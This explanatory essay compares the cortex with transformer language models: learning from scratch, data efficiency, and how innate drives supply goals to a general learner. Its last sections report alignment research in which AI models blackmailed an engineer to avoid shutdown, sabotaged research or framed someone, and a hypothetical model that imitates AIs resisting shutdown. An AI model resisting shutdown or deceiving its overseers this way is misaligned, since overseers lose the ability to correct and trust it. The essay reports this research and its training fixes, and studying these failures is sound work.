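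Cortex might combine this approach with slower learning in many layers. O'Reilly describes recent evidence that output neurons in the hippocampus and in layer 5 can change quickly to read out information that other circuits have learned gradually. Such a brain could still be a general learner, but it would learn differently from a transformer whose layers are all trained by backpropagation.

After training, a transformer language model can also learn a new task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. According to *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025), this kind of learning does not obviously conflict with biology, although the training that makes it possible still uses backpropagation. If the cortex worked this way, evolution might have done the equivalent of the training. The cortex would then begin life with useful settings, contrary to Byrnes's hypothesis.

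### Predicting the next token or any missing part

The cortex and a language model may also differ in what they predict. A language model learns to predict the next token, but Adam Marblestone suggested in the interview with Patel that an area of cortex might predict any part of its input from any other, including sights from sounds.

In a hypothetical sample of 100 moments from a child's day, a dog is visible and barking in 18, visible and silent in 12, and heard barking but not seen in 2. In the other 68, the child neither sees a dog nor hears a bark. The chance of a bark given a visible dog is 18 out of 30, or 60%, and the chance of a visible dog given a bark is 18 out of 20, or 90%. A network trained only to predict sound from sight learns the first probability and has no direct way to estimate the second, whereas the cortex as Marblestone describes it could estimate both.

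A next-token model can in principle work backwards. Given how often dogs and barks occur as well, Bayes' rule gives 0.3 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 0.9. But the calculation soon becomes impractical. In Marblestone's example, a model must fill two gaps in "the quick brown fox … the lazy dog". With a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens and one token in each gap, it would have to compare about 69 billion pairs. Large models can often fill such gaps anyway, because they learn to do so from the instructions and examples in their training text.

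When Patel asked why engineers could not train a network to predict in every direction, Marblestone agreed that this might work. Google's BERT, an early transformer, learned to fill in masked words using the text on both sides. The loss function determines what a network predicts, and the same architecture can be trained to predict in one direction or in every direction. This difference therefore counts against a close resemblance between cortex and today's language models, but hardly against a resemblance between cortex and transformers in general. It also makes the hypothetical cortex the more general learner.

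Researchers are still unsure what the cortex predicts. *Higher-level spatial prediction in natural vision across mouse visual cortex* notes that much of the evidence comes from experiments that use only a few possible stimuli and find weaker responses to the expected ones. Those results may not apply to ordinary vision. Marblestone doesn't claim to know either, and leaves open the possibility that the brain uses "crappy versions of backprop" through a few layers.

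### What the cortex starts with

A transformer usually starts training from random weights. The reader who questioned Byrnes about layer 4 also asked when a brain is in the equivalent state. That point could be when the first synapses form, after surplus connections have been pruned, at birth, or when all the senses begin to send signals. Any choice seems arbitrary because brains grow and adjust their wiring at the same time.

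Byrnes replied with a different test, asking whether a future program that did the same useful computations as the cortex, for the same reasons, could learn from scratch. The reader agreed that it could, but expected it to need a lot of genetic information. The reader was not convinced, as a matter of neuroscience, that all of this information would be in the architecture and learning rule, with none in the initial connections.

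The reader's strongest example was that cells in visual cortex prefer edges at particular angles even in animals whose eyelids have been closed since before they could see. Byrnes asked whether this was still true without retinal waves, the bursts of activity that sweep across the retina before the eyes open. The reader answered that blocking the waves disrupts the cortex badly. One strain of mutant mice, whose waves are less well coordinated in space and time, has abnormal receptive fields and fails to track moving stripes.

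Retinal waves could act as training data that the body makes. The front of a wave activates a line of neighbouring points together, so a cortical cell that strengthened inputs active at the same time could come to prefer lines. Shinnick and colleagues similarly trained networks on computer-generated brackets before showing them pictures. If cells do learn their preferences from the waves, then having those preferences when the eyes open is compatible with learning from scratch, because the learning began earlier. But the need for waves does not prove that cells learn from them, since waves might also be needed to maintain or complete connections that genes had already arranged.

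The reader also thought that learning everything from scratch would take too long without strong built-in assumptions like those of a convolutional network. Byrnes correctly answered that convolutional networks also learn from scratch, so inductive biases are compatible with his hypothesis. The reader's remaining question, why evolution wouldn't give some areas a head start if it could, is harder to answer.

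Newborn behaviour can partly test whether the cortex is useless at birth, because if it is, the brainstem and other older structures must control everything useful that a newborn does. Byrnes cites a 1991 review by Morton and Johnson, who concluded that newborns' perception and movement are controlled mainly by these structures. In 2023, Blumberg and Adolph argued that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth, and gains control gradually over the first year and beyond. They think researchers have often credited the cortex with behaviour that the brainstem produces. The superior colliculus, part of the brainstem, has its own visual system, and Marblestone says it can detect faces and threats innately.

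This evidence removes a simple objection to learning from scratch, that babies can already do things at birth. The newborn cortex could still contain something useful, because a sensory area could have well-organized circuits before it has any influence on movement.

If some areas of the cortex turn out to have useful connections from the start, Byrnes's hypothesis will be wrong for those areas. The cortex could still be a general learner, since a learner that starts with some useful connections can still learn many different things. It would resemble a slightly pretrained transformer rather than one with random weights.

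### How much experience a child gets

Patel began the interview with Marblestone by asking how people learn so much from far less data than language models receive. A child who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard 73 million by the age of ten. The networks in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, which are small by commercial standards, trained on 250 billion text tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 2,600 times as many words. A flagship model trained with 10²⁵ operations would have processed roughly 17 trillion tokens if it used 100 billion parameters for each token, or about 170,000 times the child's total in words.

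Whether a child's visual input is larger than a model's training data depends on the unit. A child whose eyes are open for 12 hours a day has had 63 million seconds of sight by the age of four. At about three eye movements a second, that is about 190 million separate glimpses, while Fang and colleagues' vision encoder received 8 billion pictures, counting repeats. But if each of the roughly two million fibres from the child's eyes carried one byte a second, the total would be about 126 trillion bytes, compared with 68 trillion for the flagship model's 17 trillion tokens at four bytes each.

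| Measure | Child | Artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 73 million by age ten | 190 billion in a research model, 13 trillion in the flagship example |
| Separate views | 190 million by age four | 8 billion, counting repeats, for Fang and colleagues' encoder |
| Raw data | 126 trillion bytes from the eyes by age four | 68 trillion bytes of tokens in the flagship example |

These are rough estimates, and counting raw bytes overstates how much information the child receives, because one moment of sight looks much like the next. The kinds of experience differ too. A child's sights, sounds and touches arrive together, and speech often refers to something in view. The child can also pick up a cup, drop it and see what happens. A multimodal model learns mostly from recordings and from text that other people wrote, and that text contains far more facts than any child could discover alone.

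The cortex could be a general learner and still need less text than a language model, since suitable inductive biases can reduce the data a learner needs. Marblestone mentions work, based on Doris Tsao's ideas about vision, that builds in the assumption that objects have surfaces and can hide one another. Such assumptions would help with nearly everything a person sees.

The gap in training data weakens the argument from transformers to the brain. Transformers show that a general method can learn language from trillions of tokens, but the cortex has to learn it from millions of words. An advocate of innate modules can accept that result and still say that no general method would learn language from so little data. A network with no parts built for language that learned to use it as well as a ten-year-old, from the same amount of experience, would answer this objection much better than another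 model trained on more data. Marblestone guesses that evolution made up the difference with many specialized loss functions, which determine what different parts of the brain learn and when.

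## Where the goals of a general learner come from

Engineers can train the same transformer architecture to predict the next word of a text, turn noise into a picture or win a game by changing the loss function or the reward. This is the main way general-purpose networks support the idea that the brain's goals come from outside its learner. If a general learner can serve almost any goal, something other than its design must determine which one it serves. In Byrnes's model, the steering subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, determines this.

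Adam Marblestone, who argued against cortical uniformity in 2014, finds this idea promising. In December 2025 he told Patel, in *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, that researchers may have neglected loss functions in favour of architectures and learning algorithms. Machine learning tends to use mathematically simple loss functions, such as next-token prediction. He thinks evolution built specialized ones, which could work as a curriculum because they would switch on at different stages of development.

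### A separation that engineers built in

In artificial networks, the separation between goals and learner is a design choice. Engineers write the loss function into the training program, outside the network, and they would do the same for a network made of many specialized modules. The success of transformers shows that a learner can work well when its goals come from outside, but not that brains are arranged this way.

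An experiment could test whether the separation between computing rewards and learning from them arises by itself. Researchers could use a process like evolution to design whole agents, without specifying which part should compute rewards, and then inspect the most successful ones. If most of them had a small fixed circuit that scored events and a much larger one that learned from the scores, that would be evidence that the separation can arise without being built in.

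After training, a transformer also runs without its loss function, and it answers questions with whatever tendencies its weights contain. But the hypothalamus stays connected for life, and its signals change with the state of the body, so food is more rewarding before a meal than after it. Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, made a similar point to Patel in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He called people "semi-RL agents" (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward) because they pursue one reward until their emotions make them tire of it, and then pursue another.

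Most of a language model's training is prediction, which is very different from wanting something. Prediction loss is low whenever the network correctly predicted what happened next, whether that was a meal or a wound, while a reward would be high for the meal and low for the wound. A cortex that learned only to predict could accurately predict a wound and have no tendency to avoid it.

Marblestone described one way in which a predictor could still serve goals. Suppose the cortex learns to predict rewards along with everything else. The brain could then fix the reward as high and have the cortex infer which plan would have led to it. By Bayes' rule,

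P(plan given reward) = P(reward given plan) × P(plan) / P(reward).

A person on a sofa might, out of habit, stay there 80% of the time and go to the kitchen 20% of the time. If the person is hungry, the chance of reward might be 90% in the kitchen and 10% on the sofa. Multiplying each habit by its chance of reward gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for the kitchen and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for the sofa, so the inferred plan is the kitchen with a probability of 0.18/0.26, or 69%. After dinner, the chance of reward might be 10% in the kitchen and 50% on the sofa, and the kitchen's probability falls to 5%. The predictor works the same way both times, and only the innate reward has changed. Nobody has shown that the cortex does this, but the example shows how an outside source could give goals to a learner that only predicts.

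Sutskever mentioned a clinical case that fits a division between intelligence and evaluation. After a brain injury, a man stopped feeling any emotion. He remained articulate and did well on tests, but he took hours to choose which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotions contribute to a value function, which estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. For example, a chess player who loses a piece can tell at once that the last move was bad. Sutskever thinks evolution may have hard-coded part of this estimate in people. The case is weak evidence for hard-coding because he did not say which part of the brain the injury damaged, and damage to the cortex could have destroyed values the man had learned.

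### Pointing innate drives at learned concepts

An outside source of goals has to pick out things that the learner has learned about. This is easy for smells, because the genome can specify a connection from the sensor for a chemical to the neurons that release dopamine, and the animal will seek that chemical out. But people also want respect, which no sensor detects. The brain has to combine many clues to work out where someone stands with other people, and if the cortex learns from scratch, the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent the answer. Byrnes gives the example of having many descendants. Natural selection would favour a desire for that, but the genome cannot attach a reward to a concept that each person has to learn and that some never do.

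This difficulty arises only if the brain learns from scratch. If everyone were born with neurons for social standing in a known place, the genome could wire those neurons to a reward, as it does with a smell sensor.

Sutskever told Patel that he knew of no good hypothesis about how evolution solved the problem. He finds it especially puzzling because social desires seem to have evolved quickly and recently, and because even people with serious mental conditions tend to have them. He speculated that evolution might have marked a location in the cortex, like GPS coordinates, and made people care about whatever activated the neurons there, but he then rejected the idea. It relied on his view that the cortex is uniform but neurons communicate mostly with their neighbours, so neurons that work on the same task form a region that lies in roughly the same place in everyone.

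Patel objected that in people born blind, another sense takes over the visual cortex. He would be surprised if these people didn't want others to like them, even though that desire usually depends partly on visual cues. Sutskever agreed and added what he considered a stronger objection. Some children have half of their brain removed, and the usual regions all end up in the remaining half. He concluded that brain regions do not have fixed locations and that the theory is false.

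Both objections are somewhat weaker than they sounded. Blindness changes what the visual cortex does, but evolution could have marked a location in a region that combines several senses instead. A better counterexample would be someone whose brain region for social standing had moved but who still desired social standing.

The hemisphere cases are closer to that, but the two halves of the brain are roughly mirror images, so evolution could have marked a matching location in each. A child who lost one would still have the other. This is consistent with how language often moves to the matching areas on the right after an early stroke on the left. However, the remaining hemisphere has to make room for extra functions, so exact coordinates would probably mark the wrong neurons in some of these children. The cases therefore make it unlikely that evolution marked a precise location in the cortex,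 but a rough one is still possible.

The effects of losing a hemisphere are compatible with goals that come from outside the cortex. Surgeons who remove or disconnect a hemisphere leave the brainstem and hypothalamus in place, so the circuits that Byrnes considers the source of innate drives survive the operation. These circuits may explain why a child still cares what other people think after surgery, though the remaining half of the cortex could also supply that desire.

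### Learned predictors of innate reactions

Marblestone thinks that Byrnes has an answer to Sutskever's question. The steering subsystem has crude senses of its own, including the visual system in the superior colliculus, and it reacts to a limited set of cues. The learning subsystem learns to predict those reactions, and the concepts that help it do so acquire their value. Marblestone explained this to Patel with a spider:

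1. Something small, dark and high in contrast moves quickly towards the body. An innate circuit makes the person flinch, and certain neurons in the hypothalamus signal the flinch. The flinch also lowers the reward, so the person learns to avoid whatever led to it.
2. Other neurons, perhaps in the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, learn to predict the flinch from what was happening up to a few seconds earlier.
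3. These predictors receive signals from the cortex, which has learned a concept of spiders. The neurons for this concept respond to a real spider, the word "spider" or a book about spiders.
4. Activity in those neurons often comes before a flinch, so the predictor comes to rely on them.
5. Someone later says, "There's a spider on your back." The superior colliculus detects nothing, but the spider concept activates the predictor, and the steering subsystem reacts.

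Patel asked how this could work when the brain had never received a teaching signal for that sentence. Marblestone replied that the predictor and the innate circuit receive different inputs. The innate circuit responds only to crude features such as size and movement, while the predictor can use any concept in the cortex, and concepts apply to many situations.

A standard learning rule shows how the value spreads. Let x₁ to xₙ be 1 or 0 according to whether each concept is active, and let the prediction be p = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. If s is 1 when the person flinches and 0 otherwise, then each weight changes by

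Δwᵢ = η(s − p)xᵢ.

Suppose η is 0.3, all the weights start at zero, and only the spider concept is active. Each encounter then removes 30% of the remaining error, so after five encounters the prediction is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. Hearing the word "spider" now produces the same prediction as seeing a spider.

Now suppose all five encounters took place in a cellar. The concepts of spider and cellar are active together each time, so they share the credit, and each ends up with a weight of about 0.5. The word "spider" or the cellar with no spider in it will each alarm the person half as much as a spider in the cellar. Uneventful visits to the cellar would lower the weight of the cellar concept, and encounters with spiders elsewhere would raise the weight of the spider concept. Which concept acquires the value of an innate reaction therefore depends partly on what else the person experiences.

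Under the simple rule, if people hear about spiders five times without flinching, the prediction falls from 0.83 to 0.14. But according to Marblestone, the prediction can itself trigger the innate reaction. In that case s would be 1, the false alarm would register as a correct prediction, and the fear would sustain itself. A complete theory has to specify when the steering subsystem acts on the prediction and when it relies on its own senses.

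Social goals would work similarly. Marblestone imagined his embarrassment if Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, heard him explain one of LeCun's theories badly on a podcast. Evolution could not have prepared his brain for LeCun or podcasts, but the steering subsystem could have crude innate cues for friendliness and status. If the brain trains a predictor on one of those cues, the cortical neurons the predictor relies on represent friendship or status for this purpose. Byrnes calls such predictors thought assessors.

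This account also relies on a fixed location, but for the predictor. The genome has to wire a group of neurons to receive a wide range of signals from the cortex and one particular teaching signal from the steering subsystem. It does not need to specify where the cortex will represent spiders or status, so the account would still work if those representations moved.

Patel's point about blindness remains a useful test of the theory. If the innate cues for friendliness were all visual, people born blind would have nothing to train the predictor with and should not develop the usual social desires. Since they do care about other people, the steering subsystem must also have suitable cues from hearing, touch or smell. Marblestone did not list these cues, and the theory is hard to refute if its proponents can add a new one whenever a counterexample appears.

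His best evidence for such predictors comes from fruit flies. In the mushroom body, a learning centre in the fly's brain, particular dopamine signals train particular groups of neurons to associate sensory information with imminent food or harm. This resembles a set of predictors, each with its own teaching signal. It does not show that mammals learn friendship the same way.

Patel thinks this account would also explain how such a small genome can produce an intelligent animal. A reward function may take only one line of code, so a thousand of them, at 60 characters a line, would fill about 60,000 bytes, less than 0.01% of the roughly 750 million bytes in the human genome. That estimate is too low for a brain, though, because a reward function that refers to a face also needs a circuit that can detect faces. Marblestone accepts that the genome has to build innate systems for vision, hearing,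 touch and navigation, and he expects much of the genome's information about the brain to go into wiring them.

### Cell types outside the cortex

If innate circuits supply most of a general learner's goals, they should need more kinds of cells than the learner does. The learner can repeat a few kinds across a large sheet and let experience adjust the connections. An innate reflex to spiders requires particular neurons to connect to one another without any learning. Marblestone thinks they most likely do this by carrying proteins that the others recognize, which would make them different types of cell.

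With k cell types, a genome could in principle set a separate rule for each of the k² directed pairs of types. Twenty types allow 400 rules, and a thousand allow a million.

According to Marblestone, atlases of the mouse brain by Fei Chen, Evan Macosko and others fit this expectation. These researchers sorted cells by gene activity and found many more unusual and specialized types in the regions that Byrnes assigns to the steering subsystem than in the cortex. Marblestone describes thousands of "really weird cells" in those regions and speculates that some serve the spider reflex and others signal that the animal is about to taste salt. Different areas of the mouse cortex also share many of their types of excitatory neuron, which is consistent with the cortex having fewer specialized types.

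The number of cell types in a region depends partly on how finely researchers divide the cells, so they can compare two regions fairly only by using the same method for both. A larger problem is that gene activity does not reveal what a cell does. As Marblestone says, nobody knows how all these cells connect or what their circuits compute. The brainstem also controls breathing, heart rate and posture, and it would need specialized cells for these jobs even if it had no influence on what the cortex learns.

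The cortex could also have innate wiring despite having few specialised cell types, because chemical gradients can guide fibres by position and so give two cells of the same type different connections. The atlases therefore support the claim that the brain has elaborate innate circuits outside the cortex, but they are much weaker evidence that those circuits supply the cortex's goals.

### Goals within the cortex

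The cortex could contain innate preferences of its own. Marblestone suggests that evolution gave different areas different loss functions. The steering subsystem might send an error signal to an area, or the area's own cells might follow a learning rule that favours certain results. The second would place a preference in the cortex itself. For example, an area that strengthened its synapses more in response to voices than to other sounds would have a preference for voices even without outside reward.

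Language may be an example. Marblestone told Patel that a few genetic changes might have connected areas for hearing with areas for memory and with social instincts. These changes may have given the cortex a new ability, or the ability may already have existed and new social instincts gave people a reason to use it. Marblestone leans towards the second view, noting that the mouse and human cortex are very similar, but he accepts that the human cortex may also have changes in its architecture.

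The sizes of human cortical areas could similarly reflect either what a general learner can do with each kind of data or what the steering subsystem rewards. Patel recalled a blog post in which Beren Millidge wrote that the areas for sight and hearing grew disproportionately between other primates and humans, while those for smell did not. As Patel remembered it, Millidge's explanation was that a larger network gains less from data about smells. Patel proposed instead that social rewards made it more important to watch and listen to other people.

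An experiment could test whether a cortical area's preferences come from outside the cortex. Researchers would block signals from the steering subsystem to one cortical area in a young animal while leaving its sensory input intact. If the area still came to favour voices over equally common sounds, the preference would have to come from the area itself or from patterns in the input. If it treated all sounds alike, an outside source would be more likely. Either result would be compatible with learning from scratch, which allows innate learning rules.

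### Aims that come from data

Language models suggest another possibility, that a predictive learner takes on aims from the data it predicts. Anthropic's *persona selection model* is a theory of why AI assistants behave so much like humans. Anthropic trains its assistant Claude to be warm and to have a good character, but it describes human-like behaviour as the default and says it would not know how to train an assistant without it.

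Imitation produces this result because a language model's prediction is also its action. Suppose its training data includes stories in which someone threatens to shut down a computer, and the computer ends up resisting in 30% of them. A model that predicts these stories well will continue them with resistance about 30% of the time, even though training never rewarded resistance as such. If engineers then connect its output to an email account, the model will send the text it predicts as emails.

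In this case the loss function still comes from outside the network, but it does not specify the goals the network acquires. The claim that goals come from outside the learner can therefore mean that an outside circuit determines what the learner tries to achieve, which Byrnes's hypothesis requires. It can also mean only that an outside rule determines how it learns, which is mostly what language models demonstrate.

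A person, by contrast, can predict that a friend will eat a slice of cake without automatically eating one too. For the person to acquire a goal by imitation, something must make them want to copy the friend, perhaps an innate desire for approval or an innate tendency to imitate. Language models also learn from text written by people who already had hunger, fear and ambition. Imitation can explain how goals spread between learners, but the first people to have them must have got them another way.

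Sutskever told Patel that he thought a model could acquire something like the value function that emotions provide from pretraining, but that this was not completely obvious.

### How trained-in values generalize

Anthropic has tested how well it can change a model's values after the model has learned from human text. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

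The group considered whether later training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which consisted largely of ordinary conversations and did not prepare the model to act on its own. In an unfamiliar situation, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted like an AI character in one. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

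To test this explanation, the group trained a model on 14 million tokens of invented stories about AIs that acted well. Misbehaviour fell significantly, even though the stories were not about blackmail or the other test scenarios. In a larger experiment, the group combined such stories with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

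Other experiments compared ways of teaching the right behaviour directly.

| Additional training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Average misbehaviour in the three dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with answers that reason about ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
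| More examples with ethical reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

In the last row, the model only advised other people and never had to resist a temptation itself, yet it improved as much as a model trained on 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the test. It also did better on a broader set of safety tests. The quality of the advice mattered. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

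Training on dilemmas close to the test generalized less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods.

Earlier training documents also affect what a model learns from examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values they were supposed to have, before the usual training on good behaviour. Two models given identical training afterwards could adopt different values if their earlier documents differed.

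Later experience at Anthropic has been less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training, which aims to give models the intended values, often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude Mythos 5.2 can also solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, which makes it harder to check its values from what it writes.

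These findings are consistent with one another. An example of good behaviour fits many rules, such as "do not blackmail people" and "behave well in stories about being shut down", and a model that learns the second rule will do badly in other situations. Explaining the reasons for the behaviour makes the model more likely to learn the first. The spider in the cellar was a similar case, because the alarm could attach to either concept. In both cases, a teaching signal that is correct every time can still produce a value that is too narrow or attached to the wrong thing.

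If Byrnes is right about the brain, people with identical innate circuits should come to value different things if they learn different concepts, much as Li and colleagues' models did. This prediction is reasonable, but experiments on language models cannot confirm it. *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety*, a LessWrong post, argues that language models are trained so differently from how humans learn that we should not expect even a model that acts like a particular person to develop as that person would. It especially cites reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which rewards success however the model achieves it.

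Anthropic's models also differ from infants in that they learn about the world before they receive most of their training in values. By then they have a concept of honesty, which engineers can refer to in words. The steering subsystem can't use words, and it has to start before the infant has concepts for its signals to attach to. But it can keep correcting a person for decades, in every situation they meet.

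That continual correction might explain why people's social desires seem more reliable than the values Anthropic has trained into Claude. Sutskever's remarks to Patel suggest another explanation. He thinks current models generalize much worse than people in every domain, and that their difficulty in learning human values may be one example. If so, adding a better imitation of the hypothalamus to a transformer would not be enough to give it dependable values.
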